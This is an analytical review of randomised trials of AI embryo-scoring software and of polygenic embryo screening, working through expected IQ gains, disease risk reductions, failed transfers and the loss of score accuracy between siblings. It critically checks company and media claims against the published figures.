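Alife Health's Embryo Predict scores each embryo using a single microscope image, the patient's age and the embryo's day of development. The US device regulator, the FDA, cleared it for sale in May 2026 and published a summary of LOTUS, the company's randomised trial (FDA, 2026). Seven American clinics enrolled 444 patients between 2022 and 2024. In one group, embryologists chose embryos by their usual grading. In the other, they also saw the software's score, which they overruled for 25 of 133 patients.

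The main analysis included only the 283 patients who had an embryo transferred and at least two suitable ones to choose from. The clinical pregnancy rate was 72.9% (97 of 133) with the software and 68.0% (102 of 150) without it, a difference of 4.9 points (95% interval −5.7 to 15.6). The software counted as noninferior because the interval excluded a drop of 10 points, the margin Alife had set.

Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, contrasts this success with iDAScore's failure and concludes that each product needs its own evaluation. That may be good advice, but these two trials don't show that the products differ. Their intervals overlap heavily, and the opposite verdicts come from the margins:

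| Trial | Difference in points (95% interval) | With a 5-point margin | With a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDAScore | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | Noninferiority not shown | Noninferior |
| LOTUS | +4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) | Noninferiority not shown | Noninferior |

LOTUS was small, and its interval is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large benefit. The FDA's summary states that the data do not support improved pregnancy outcomes compared with standard care. MedTech Spectrum's *Alife Health Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Embryo Assessment Tool* presented the trial as support for the product without giving its result.

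Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* reports that a small randomised trial from 2025 found AI "just as good as, if not better than" traditional selection. It doesn't name the trial, but this is probably LOTUS, which fits the description. Ovation Fertility (2025) also announced a talk by Oleksii Barash on a randomised trial of AI embryo selection, at an American conference that October. Chang, writing in September 2026, still cites LOTUS as a conference report awaiting peer review and rates its risk of bias as high. If the trial is LOTUS, "if not better" is generous, because chance could easily explain the difference it found.

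Alife also ran a study, ROVER, that assembled 1,257 imaginary patients from 438 previously transferred embryos with known outcomes, matching the embryos by age group, race and whether they had had chromosome testing. The software's first choice had led to pregnancy in 62.3% of cases, and the embryologists' choices in 61.0%. Yet 62.6% of all 438 embryos had led to pregnancy. Unless some embryos appeared far more often than others, picking at random would have done about as well as either method. The software's AUC in LOTUS was 0.72–0.73, but its score includes the patient's age, which doesn't help choose between embryos from patients of similar age.

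Alife highlights 255 cases in which the software disagreed with the unanimous choice of five embryologists. The software's choice had succeeded 63.1% of the time and the embryologists' choice 54.5%. This is the most encouraging result for AI in the cases where it could matter, but many of the imaginary patients share the same embryos, so it is weaker evidence than 255 separate cases would be.

### Other comparisons in clinics

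A larger trial, with nearly 1,600 participants in Britain and Hong Kong, tested the embryo scoring built into a time-lapse system. *Clinical outcomes among three embryo incubation and selection methods in the study* (2024), published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives a live birth rate of 33.7% when clinics chose embryos by the system's score and 33.0% with ordinary incubators and grading. Scientific American reports only those two figures. In a third group, embryos grew undisturbed, as in the scored group, but embryologists graded them in the standard way, and the live birth rate was 36.6%. Comparing these two groups is the fairest test of the scoring itself. The rate was slightly higher without the score, but none of the differences among the three groups was statistically significant.

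The most favourable result comes from a non-randomised cohort study, *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, which followed 1,172 patients at six British clinics. The clinics used conventional grading for six months and iDAScore for another six. The clinical pregnancy rate was 38.1% (223 of 585) with conventional grading and 45.7% (268 of 587) with iDAScore. The researchers describe this as a 40% increase in the odds of pregnancy, which sounds larger than a rise of 7.6 percentage points.

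The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, weight, hormone levels and diagnosis. But anything else that changed between the two periods, such as staff or laboratory conditions, could also have raised the rate. The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. If the software and the embryologists agreed as often as in the randomised trial, an overall gain of 7.6 points would require a gain of about 22 points in the cases where they disagreed. That trial tested the same generation of the software and found no gain close to that size.

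The headline *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) is too harsh, given that LOTUS met its target. The article's more careful statement, that these tools have done no better than embryologists in randomised trials, is accurate.

### A better order does not create more embryos

Even a perfect ranking would have a limited effect on how many patients eventually have a baby. Suppose a patient has three frozen blastocysts with 50%, 40% and 20% chances of leading to a birth, and she transfers them one at a time until one succeeds or none are left. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%, so her chance of having a baby is 76% regardless of the order.

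The order does change how long she waits. If she starts with the best embryo, she has a 50% chance of success at the first transfer and needs 1.8 transfers on average. If she starts with the worst, those figures are 20% and about 2.3. A good ranking can therefore spare her a failed transfer and the weeks it takes. Dirican argues that ranking could plausibly improve only the time to pregnancy, the miscarriage rate per transfer and the number of transfers per birth.

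This reasoning assumes that patients use all their embryos. Some run out of money or can't face another failure, and the order matters a lot for a patient who stops after one transfer. Software can also change the total if clinics let it decide which embryos to keep. In the iDAScore trial, clinics could freeze some embryos in the software group that fell short of the usual criteria if they scored at least 5. Clinics froze an average of 4.8 embryos per patient in that group and 4.1 in the control group. Illingworth and colleagues did not follow up later transfers of the frozen embryos, so it's unclear whether the extra embryos led to more babies.

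Researchers running a trial in Brussels aim to randomise 1,325 patients who plan to freeze all their embryos, according to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces. The clinic will transfer the embryos one at a time, in the order set by either iDAScore or an embryologist. The main outcome is the wait for a clinical pregnancy, measured by the number of transfers needed. The trial will also compare pregnancy rates after the first transfer, so it should show whether the 12-point deficit in frozen transfers was due to chance. Live birth isn't a listed outcome, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2028.

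Another planned trial, registered as *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* (2026), does use live birth after the first transfer as its main outcome, and will also count births over a year. It will randomise 520 patients who are aged 35–43 or have had repeated miscarriages. The AI combines the embryo's appearance with a chromosome test on DNA shed by the embryo into its culture fluid, so a good result would not show that grading images helps. If about 35% of the control group have a baby, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 12 percentage points or more, which is far larger than any randomised trial of image scoring has found overall.

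## How much can choosing on a polygenic score be expected to change?

The usefulness of a polygenic score for choosing an embryo depends on how much the resulting child would differ from the one the couple would have had anyway. The usual measure is the expected gain, which is the average improvement from choosing the top-scored embryo instead of a random one. The children selected so far are too young for researchers to measure this gain, so the published figures come from calculations, which are short for a trait such as IQ.

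### From R² to IQ points

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that Herasight's score for cognitive ability explains 16% of the variance among participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. We assume for now that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers. The next section examines that assumption.

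1. Predicted IQs vary less than real ones. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so across the population the predictions have a standard deviation of √0.16 × 15 = 6 points.
2. Embryos from the same parents vary less than strangers. Their scores have half the variance, which brings the standard deviation down to 6 ÷ √2 = 4.2 points.
3. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For ten draws, the figure is 1.54. So the top-scored of five embryos has a predicted IQ about 4.9 points above the cohort's average, and the top-scored of ten about 6.5 points above.

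In one line:

expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normals) × √(R²/2) × standard deviation of the trait

The factor of one half in the second step comes from how parents pass on variants. A parent with two copies of a variant, or none, passes the same number of copies to every embryo. Only a parent with exactly one copy creates differences, because each embryo has an even chance of inheriting it, which adds ¼ to the variance in the number of copies. If the variant's frequency is p, a parent has exactly one copy with probability 2p(1−p). Two parents therefore produce an average variance of 2 × 2p(1−p) × ¼ = p(1−p) among their embryos, which is half the population variance of 2p(1−p).

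This assumes that the parents are no more genetically alike than strangers. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) tested the halving in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* by pairing real people's genomes at random and simulating embryos from them. The variance among the simulated siblings was 4% below the expected half for a schizophrenia score and 14% below it for a Crohn's disease score, so the formula slightly overstates the expected change.

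| Embryos | Top score above the cohort's average | Gain in IQ over a random embryo | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 SD | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 SD | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 SD | 4.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 6.5 points | 13.1 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of embryos. Going from five embryos to ten adds only 1.6 points, and a thousand embryos would give only about twice the gain of ten. A better score helps more, but the gain is proportional to the square root of R², so R² has to quadruple for the gain to double.

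Expected changes are averages, and an individual child could differ widely from them. For a couple whose own scores are average, the highest-scoring of five embryos would have an expected IQ of about 105, with a 95% range of roughly 78 to 132. Choosing that embryo would lower the chance of the child's IQ being below 100 from 50% to about 36%.

### The early estimate

The first thorough estimate was about half as large. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated that choosing the top-scored of five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height. The two numbers match by coincidence. The height score was a much better predictor, with an R² of 24% compared with about 4% for IQ. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* points out that the gain in height is much larger relative to the normal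 spread. The height gain is about 40% of a standard deviation, compared with about 17% for IQ.

The researchers derived a version of the formula above and tested it on simulated embryos. For height they used the genomes of 102 real Ashkenazi Jewish couples, and for IQ they used those of 919 young Greek men, paired at random in the simulation. They generated up to 50 embryos per couple by imitating how chromosomes mix when a parent makes eggs or sperm. The average gains were close to the formula's predictions. Real and randomly matched couples gave similar results for height, so the tendency of tall people to marry each other seems to have made little difference in this group.

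A stronger test used 28 large families with adult children, almost ten per family on average. Karavani and colleagues treated each family's children as if they were a set of embryos and "chose" the one with the highest polygenic score for height. On average, the chosen child was taller than the family's mean by about the predicted amount. But in five families the chosen child was shorter than the mean, and in only seven was the chosen child the tallest. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven children from each family, the top scorer was the tallest about 31.5% of the time, compared with 14% for a random pick. These results are for height, which is one of the traits that polygenic scores predict best.

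Most circulating IQ estimates are consistent with the same formula, with different assumptions about the score and the number of embryos. Faster, Please!'s *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that current models explain 5–10% of cognitive differences and might yield three or four points. With five embryos, the formula gives 2.8 to 3.9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older online analysis, assumed that a score could capture a third of the variance and put the upper limit at nine points for the best of ten embryos, compared with 9.4 from the formula.

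Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes Herasight's predictor as adding six to nine IQ points. At an R² of 16%, an expected gain of six points requires choosing among about eight embryos, and nine points requires more than thirty. A patient with three blastocysts should expect a gain of less than four points, even before allowing for failed transfers.

### What would 14.3 points measure?

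In November 2026 several outlets reported a larger number for Vitruvian, a new set of models from Nucleus Genomics, but they described it differently. Simplify's company profile, *Nucleus Genomics*, reports a claim that the model "can add 14 IQ points", although it notes that Nucleus's whitepaper shows a smaller real-world gain. Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026) describes a gap between a couple's embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) is the most specific, giving a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos.

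The first description is almost certainly wrong. The score would need an R² of about 0.77 for the best of ten embryos to be 14.3 points above a random one. Karavani and colleagues assume that all genetic influences together explain 60–80% of the variance in IQ, so the score would have to capture nearly all of them, and no existing score comes near that.

A gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos is much more plausible. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so the lowest embryo is expected to be as far below the average as the highest is above it, and the gap is twice the gain. The gap would be 13.1 points with an R² of 0.16 and 14.3 with an R² of 0.19.

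On that reading, the gain from using the test is about 7.2 points with ten embryos and 5.4 with five. The larger number is the difference between the best embryo and the worst, but a couple without the test would choose on other grounds and, as far as IQ is concerned, get an average embryo rather than the worst one.

The gap is also of little use for judging the quality of the score unless the company explains how it calculated the gap. A score with an R² of only about 0.10 would produce a 14.3-point gap among ten unrelated people, because strangers' scores vary more than siblings' do. If the company calculated the gap this way, choosing among ten sibling embryos would offer a gain of about five points.

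Comparing the top and bottom fifths of the population would exaggerate the benefit even more, because only about 1.7% of couples with two embryos would have one in each fifth.

### Why disease risks fall further

For diseases, the same selection can produce much more impressive percentages. On the liability scale, a disease that affects 10% of people has a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If a score has an R² of 0.20 on that scale, choosing the lowest-scored of five embryos lowers the expected liability by 1.16 × √0.10 = 0.37 standard deviations.

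The threshold is now 1.65 units above the expected liability. The standard deviation has also fallen slightly, to 0.97, because the lowest scores from different couples vary less than scores picked at random. The threshold is therefore 1.70 standard deviations away, and about 4.5% of a normal distribution lies beyond it, so the risk has fallen by more than half.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
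|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10% | 1% |
| R² on the liability scale | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fall in expected liability | 0.37 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Risk for the lowest-scored of five | 4.5% | 0.44% |
| Relative risk reduction | 55% | 56% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5.5 points | 0.56 points |
| Couples screened per case avoided | about 18 | about 180 |

The relative reductions are almost identical, while the absolute reductions differ tenfold. Lencz and colleagues give schizophrenia as a real example. Choosing among five embryos using a score that explained about 8% of the variance in liability would cut the risk by 52%. But since at most 1% of people develop the illness, the chance of avoiding it would rise only from 99% to about 99.5%.

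A modest shift in liability can halve the number of cases because most affected people are only just above the threshold. Lencz and colleagues illustrate this with IQ. Suppose a doctor diagnosed "cognitive impairment" in anyone with an IQ under 70. About a third of those people would have IQs between 67.5 and 70. Adding 2.5 points to everyone's IQ would eliminate about a third of the diagnoses, though nobody's abilities would have changed much.

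Doctors diagnose high blood pressure and high cholesterol when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a person just below it is hardly healthier than one just above it. For these conditions, the relative reduction in risk overstates the benefit to health. This is less of a problem for a disease such as cancer, where crossing the threshold usually means a large change in a person's life.

Lencz and colleagues also tested their equations on real genomes. They made 5,000 virtual couples from people with and without schizophrenia, and did the same for Crohn's disease. Choosing the lowest-scored of five simulated embryos reduced the predicted risk of either disease by up to about 45%, slightly less than the theoretical estimate. This broadly confirms the model's assumption about how inheritance spreads out the scores. The risks were still predictions, because simulated embryos have no health outcomes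 to observe.

The absolute benefit is larger when there is a family history of the disease. For a disease with a prevalence of 5% and a score with an R² of 0.10, Lencz and colleagues calculate that a child with one affected parent has a 10.0% risk, and that choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five would reduce it to 5.8%. This reduction of 4.2 percentage points is almost as large as the average person's total risk of 5%.

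### Avoiding the worst is not choosing the best

These reductions depend on transferring the embryo with the lowest score. A couple would lose most of the benefit if they used the test only to rule out embryos with alarmingly high scores and let the embryologist choose among the rest. Doctors already use polygenic scores in a similar way to find adults at unusually high risk.

Lencz and colleagues compared the two strategies for a couple with five embryos. If the couple excluded only embryos with scores in the top 2% of the population, the relative risk reduction stayed below 10% for every score with an R² of up to 0.10. Even with an R² of 0.30, which they regard as about the best achievable in the foreseeable future, the reduction was 20% for a disease affecting 1% of people and 3% for one affecting 20%. The benefit grew as the couple excluded a wider range of high scores, and peaked at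 a cut-off somewhere between the top quarter and the top half.

Excluding only embryos with extremely high scores lowers risk little, because few embryos have such scores and most people who develop a common disease don't have them either. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 10% and an R² of 0.20, excluding embryos in the top 5% of scores would lower the risk only to about 9%, while choosing the embryo with the lowest score would lower it to 4.5%.

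However, selecting for the lowest score means ordering transfers by a disease score even when all of a couple's embryos are at ordinary risk, so the couple may pass over an embryo that looks more likely to implant. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing by a breast cancer score with choosing by the embryologist's grade. The two methods' choices typically differed by only about 10–12 points in score ranking, and the researchers could not say whether such a difference would affect a child's health.

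### Why the scores look worse as a screening test

In *Want a tall, smart child?*, Polyakov (2026) writes that a University of Melbourne group assessed polygenic scores for embryos with the framework used for any medical screening test and found the predictions "extremely uncertain". He calls the modelled benefits "vanishingly small", perhaps a few IQ points and 1–3 centimetres of height.

A screening test such as a mammogram has to separate people who have a disease from those who don't. Doctors therefore want to know what share of the cases it detects and how many healthy people it flags by mistake. By those standards even a good polygenic score does badly. Imagine 10,000 adults, 1,000 of whom will develop a disease, and a score with an R² of 0.20. If a laboratory flags the 500 people with the highest scores:

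- about 170 of the 500 will develop the disease, and 330 will not;
- about 830 of the 1,000 future patients will receive no warning.

Choosing the lowest-scored of five embryos cuts the risk of the disease from 10% to 4.5%. Yet the same score would be hard to get approved as a general screening test for that disease, because it misses 83% of cases and about two-thirds of the people it flags are false positives.

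Both results are correct because they describe different uses of the score. The screening measures show how poorly it identifies who will fall ill. Embryo selection only requires choosing an embryo whose risk is lower on average, so it can reduce the number of cases across many selections even though the score can't reliably predict whether a particular child will fall ill.

For a couple who already have several healthy embryos, the expected reduction in risk is more useful. If the assumptions hold, a fall of 5.5 percentage points in the risk of a serious disease is not negligible. The screening measures are more useful to a couple whose only embryo is flagged as "high risk", since a ranking cannot help them and most such embryos would never develop the disease. These measures also help guard against treating a low score as a promise of health.

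Polyakov's other objections apply whichever measure one uses. The scores come from data on people now in their fifties and sixties, who grew up with different food, schools and medicine. A variant that raised their risk of diabetes may matter more or less for a child born today. He also warns that fertile couples who choose IVF only for polygenic screening take on its medical risks, including high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth. The expected gain does not account for these risks.

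### What shrinks the gain in practice

The calculations so far assume five or ten embryos, each of which would result in a birth if transferred. Real cohorts are often smaller. The 581 couples described in the first section averaged 2.8 biopsied blastocysts, and only about half of those were euploid. The expected gain in IQ is 2.4 points with two embryos and zero with one.

Transfers also fail. If the top-scored embryo doesn't implant, the couple moves on to the second and gains nothing from the first one's high score. The benefit depends on how many embryos would have led to a birth, which nobody knows when choosing. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) were the first to include this in the model, in *PEStimate*, which introduces a free online calculator. They conclude that earlier studies, including their own, overestimated the reduction in risk.

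Failed transfers reduce the expected gain substantially. Suppose each of five embryos has an independent 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the couple transfers them in order of score until one succeeds. Among couples who have a baby, the expected gain falls from 4.9 IQ points to 2.8. With ten embryos, it falls from 6.5 to 4.7. If Nucleus's 14.3-point gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of ten siblings, the same assumptions give an expected gain of about five points with ten embryos and three with five.

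Disease reductions shrink in the same way:

| Lowest-scored of five embryos | Starting risk | If every embryo would be born | If each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease, R² 0.20 | 10% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Rare disease, R² 0.10 | 1% | 0.44% | 0.65% |
| Type 2 diabetes, R² 0.21 | 19.9% | 10.4% | 14.2% |

The diabetes row uses the prevalence and R² that Klausner and colleagues took from Herasight's work. The relative reduction drops from 48% to 29%. Klausner and colleagues note that earlier models predicted reductions of up to 50% for diseases such as schizophrenia under ideal conditions, but those models assumed that any embryo transferred would be born.

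A clinic that enters the average number of births into the formula will still overestimate the expected gain. Suppose a couple is equally likely to have one viable embryo or five. The average of three would give a gain of 3.6 IQ points, but the couple gains nothing with one embryo and 4.9 points with five, an average of about 2.5. Because each additional embryo adds less than the one before, uncertainty about the number always lowers the expected benefit. Klausner and colleagues prove this for relative risk reduction and find that the error is substantial until a cycle yields around four or five potential births.

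They also criticise the calculators that companies offer customers. Genomic Prediction's calculator overstates the reduction in risk because it is based on unrelated people, whose scores vary more than those of siblings. Orchid's and Herasight's calculators rely on simulations run in advance for particular diseases and scores. None of the three accounts for failed embryo transfers.

For some couples, *PEStimate* gives reductions far below 50%. In one example, one partner has schizophrenia and the couple has an average of four euploid embryos, each with a 50% chance of birth. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduces the child's risk of schizophrenia from 7.95% to 6.43%, so about 66 such couples would need to use the test to prevent one case. In another example, a couple has two embryos that would both lead to births and excludes those in the top 10% of risk for coronary artery disease.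 The risk falls from 8.3% to 7.91%, which prevents one case for every 256 couples.

Most customers will receive more than one score, and choosing on several at once reduces the gain on each. Karavani and colleagues show that with T unrelated traits, all given equal weight, the gain on each is 1/√T of the gain from choosing on that trait alone. A couple choosing on four traits would therefore get half the gain on each. For IQ, with five embryos and a 50% chance of birth, the gain would be about 1.4 points.

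Selecting on four traits halves the gain on each, but the couple gains on all four, so the total gain in standard deviations is twice that from selecting on one trait alone. This is the best argument for combining disease risks into a single index, as some companies do. But a report that lists the maximum benefit for each disease separately would still be misleading, because the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes is usually not the one with the lowest risk of breast cancer or the highest predicted IQ.

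The gain shrinks further when the scores are negatively correlated. With two equally weighted traits whose scores have a correlation of −0.3, the gain on each trait falls to 59% of what selecting on that trait alone would give, compared with 71% if the scores were unrelated. At a correlation of −1, any embryo that scored better on one trait would score worse on the other by the same amount, so there would be nothing to gain from choosing.

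Selection can also do harm if a couple looks at only one score. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, so choosing on IQ alone would raise those risks somewhat. Lencz and colleagues estimated this effect for pairs of diseases, using five embryos and scores with an R² of 0.10. Few pairs are negatively correlated genetically, and a typical correlation among those is −0.1. At that level, selecting against one disease raises the risk of the other by about 6% of its starting value. At −0.3, the most negative correlation they found reported, the increase reaches 22% for a disease that affects 1% of people. The couple would lower the risk of the first disease from 1% to 0.44% and raise that of the second from 1% to 1.22%, which is still a net benefit if the two diseases are equally serious.

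## How much accuracy is lost when siblings are compared?

The gains calculated in the previous section assume that a difference in score predicts as large a difference in the trait between siblings as between strangers. For some traits, the difference between siblings is much smaller. The weights in a polygenic score measure correlations, and a variant can be correlated with a trait without affecting the person who carries it. Any part of a correlation that comes from ancestry, parents or home doesn't help rank a couple's embryos, because they share all three. The score therefore predicts differences between siblings less well, which is called within-family shrinkage.

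### Where the extra accuracy comes from

One source is the home that parents create. Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026), in *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, give smoking as an example. Parents with variants that make them more likely to smoke are also more likely to raise their children around cigarettes. Children who inherit those variants smoke more, and their siblings who don't inherit them also smoke somewhat more. Geneticists call this an indirect genetic effect, or genetic nurture. A study that compares unrelated people attributes both influences to the child's own variants, but choosing an embryo without those variants would not change the parents' smoking.

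Ancestry can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a harmless variant is common in a mining region where dust damages people's lungs. A national study would link the variant to lung disease, but the variant wouldn't help predict which of two siblings from the region will get the disease, because both breathe the same dust. Researchers try to correct for each person's ancestry using statistical summaries called principal components, but the correction is incomplete.

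The third source is that people choose partners who resemble them, or who differ from them in consistent ways. In an example from *Reading tea leaves?* (2019), people who drink more tea tend to have children with taller people. The children inherit tea-drinking variants from one parent and height variants from the other, so a tea variant starts to predict height among unrelated people. It mostly doesn't predict height differences between siblings, because parents pass on different chromosomes independently. A child who receives the tea variants is no more likely than a sibling to receive height variants from another chromosome.

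When tall people tend to marry tall people, variants that increase height become correlated, so the measured effect of each one includes part of the effects of the others. In the long run, the effect measured in the population is 1/(1 − r) times the true one, where r is the correlation between the parents' genetic contributions to the trait, according to *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025). A correlation of 0.1 inflates the measured effect by 11%. Larger samples don't reduce this bias, and adjusting for principal components doesn't fully remove it, according to *A high-dimensional perspective of assortative mating* (2026).

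The direct genetic effect, meaning the causal effect of a person's own genes on that person, is what matters for choosing an embryo. "Direct" excludes only the effects of other people's genes. *Estimating effects of parents' cognitive and non-cognitive skills on offspring education* points out that direct effects still work through the environment. For example, a variant that makes a child enjoy reading can raise her exam results only if she has books.

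### Subtracting one sibling from another

The simplest way to isolate direct effects is to compare differences between siblings:

Y₁ − Y₂ = δ(X₁ − X₂) + ε

Here X₁ and X₂ are the siblings' polygenic scores, Y₁ and Y₂ are their outcomes, and ε is everything else that makes their outcomes differ. The slope δ is the difference in outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in score. Subtracting one sibling's values from the other's cancels out whatever they share. Researchers then estimate β, the slope among unrelated people, and calculate δ/β. A ratio of 1 means the slope doesn't shrink when siblings are compared, and 0 means the score does not predict differences between siblings' outcomes.

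Suppose that strangers whose scores are one standard deviation apart differ by 6 IQ points on average, while siblings with the same gap in score differ by 3, a ratio of 0.5. The expected gain from selection is proportional to this difference, so choosing among five embryos would gain about 2.5 points instead of 4.9.

Variance explained falls faster than the slope because it depends on the slope's square. If the slope within families is half the slope in the general population, the R² is a quarter as large. A critic can therefore say that a score loses three-quarters of its predictive power within families, while a seller can describe the same result as keeping half of the benefit.

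Sibling differences give imprecise estimates, especially for diseases that few siblings have. A more efficient method compares each child's score with the parents' average, since the child's departure from that average is random. Most studies lack the parents' DNA, but researchers can infer much of it from siblings who inherited different stretches. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* introduced snipar, software that reconstructs the parental genotypes. Both Orchid and Herasight have used it.

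### Education shrinks most

*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* provides the clearest comparison of traits. It used data from Britain and Sweden on about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with both parents genotyped.

| Score | Ratio δ/β (95% interval) | Loss of expected gain | Loss of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | 0.556 (0.52–0.60) | 44% | 69% |
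| Cognitive performance | 0.824 (0.76–0.89) | 18% | 32% |
| Height | 0.910 (0.89–0.93) | 9% | 17% |
| Body mass index | 0.962 (0.93–1.00) | 4% | 7% |

All three sources of shrinkage probably contribute to the education result. Educated parents can pass on money and expectations as well as genes, and partners' education scores were more alike than matching on schooling alone could explain.

Norwegian data show a broadly similar pattern. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, had DNA from 44,017 sets of mother, father and child. They took variants that earlier studies had linked to a trait and measured how much the associations weakened after accounting for the parents' genes. The drop was 11% for height at age seven (95% interval 8–15%) and 23% for school achievement at age ten (18–28%). The estimates for depressive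 symptoms (16%, interval 3–28%) and sleep duration (29%, interval 9–49%) are much less certain.

Ancestry may be a bigger problem than researchers had assumed. Tan and colleagues combined family data from 17 groups of participants and found that influences unrelated to direct effects made up about 11% of the variance in measured effects for height, 48% for education and 59% for depressive symptoms. They had already corrected for ancestry using principal components, but still think leftover ancestry differences are probably the main cause. These percentages cover the whole genome, where most variants have little or no effect, so the variants most strongly linked to a trait are probably less affected.

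Researchers can instead build a score from direct effects. Tan and colleagues' education score built this way lost little accuracy within families, but because family data are scarce, it explained only 1.8% of the variance, compared with 5.3% for a conventional score. If the conventional score's correlation with education shrinks by the usual factor of 0.556 within families, the two scores would be about equally useful for ranking embryos (√0.018 = 0.134, and 0.556 × √0.053 = 0.128).

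The evidence on intelligence conflicts. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* attributed about half of the predictive power of its intelligence and education scores to differences between families. *Family income and polygenic scores are independently but not interactively associated with cognitive performance* found that, among 5,549 children aged nine and ten, differences between families accounted for most of the association between polygenic scores and cognitive performance. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) estimated that common variants explain 14% of the variation in cognitive ability through direct effects, compared with 24% by the conventional method. Tan and colleagues could not replicate that gap and estimated 19% with both methods. Some of the disagreement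 may come from how researchers build the scores, since a score that uses data on years of schooling will also lose some of the predictive power that education scores lose between siblings. Herasight left education out of its score for this reason.

### Diseases

Academic evidence on diseases is more limited, because a test needs many families in which one sibling is ill and another is not. Kelly and colleagues used sibling pairs like this from the UK Biobank and counted how often the affected sibling had the higher score. They did the same with unrelated pairs with similar age gaps.

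| | Sibling pairs tested | Correct, unrelated pairs | Correct, siblings | Loss of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 3,756 | 57.8% | 55.0% | 36% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 2,512 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 23% |
| Breast cancer | 598 | 56.4% | 54.3% | 32% |
| Prostate cancer | 147 | 61.2% | 61.9% | None (6% increase) |
| Educational attainment | 4,140 | 60.6% | 54.2% | 60% |

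These losses look much worse than a ratio close to 1 would suggest, but part of each comes from the smaller spread of siblings' scores. Under the liability model, the smaller spread alone would reduce above-chance accuracy by roughly 20–30%. The formula for the expected gain already includes this effect through the factor of one half, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

That leaves little or no additional loss for diabetes and breast cancer, perhaps some for coronary disease, and a great deal for education. The cancer results are imprecise, since chance alone could move the sibling figure by four percentage points either way with 598 pairs and by eight with 147.

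### What the companies tested

Companies, or researchers linked to them, have published most of the within-family tests of disease scores.

| Study | Company link | People tested | Result within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* | Herasight | Siblings, with reconstructed parental scores | No decrease found for 16 of 17 diseases |
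| *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* | Herasight | 4,642 British sibling pairs | Ratio 0.88 (0.78–0.97) |
| Bechor, in *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* | Orchid | 46,194 people in 24,879 families | Ratios of 0.92–1.04 for seven conditions |
| Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* | Nucleus and others | 40,872 siblings in 18,840 families | Comparable to population results for eight of nine diseases |
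| Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* | Genomic Prediction | Tens of thousands of siblings | Most of the power typically remained for 26 scores |

In all of these results, scores for common diseases lose little accuracy when siblings are compared. As with the iDAScore trial, though, finding no significant decrease doesn't rule one out, and the wider a result's interval, the weaker its evidence that accuracy holds up.

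Bechor's guide for Orchid gives enough detail to check. The last column below shows each interval for the within-family slope divided by the population slope, ignoring the uncertainty in the population slope.

| Condition | Cases | Ratio | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 2,719 | 1.04 | 0.93–1.21 |
| Breast cancer | 1,881 | 0.99 | 0.88–1.12 |
| Prostate cancer | 1,182 | 0.98 | 0.78–1.13 |
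| Coronary artery disease | 2,003 | 0.97 | 0.79–1.14 |
| Severe obesity | 728 | 0.93 | 0.61–1.17 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 2,004 | 0.93 | 0.39–1.46 |
| Major depression | 624 | 0.92 | 0.39–1.46 |

For diabetes and breast cancer, these figures rule out a large loss. For depression, the score could have lost anywhere from none to more than half of its power. The guide lists exactly the same slopes and intervals for atrial fibrillation as for depression, even though atrial fibrillation had three times as many cases, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

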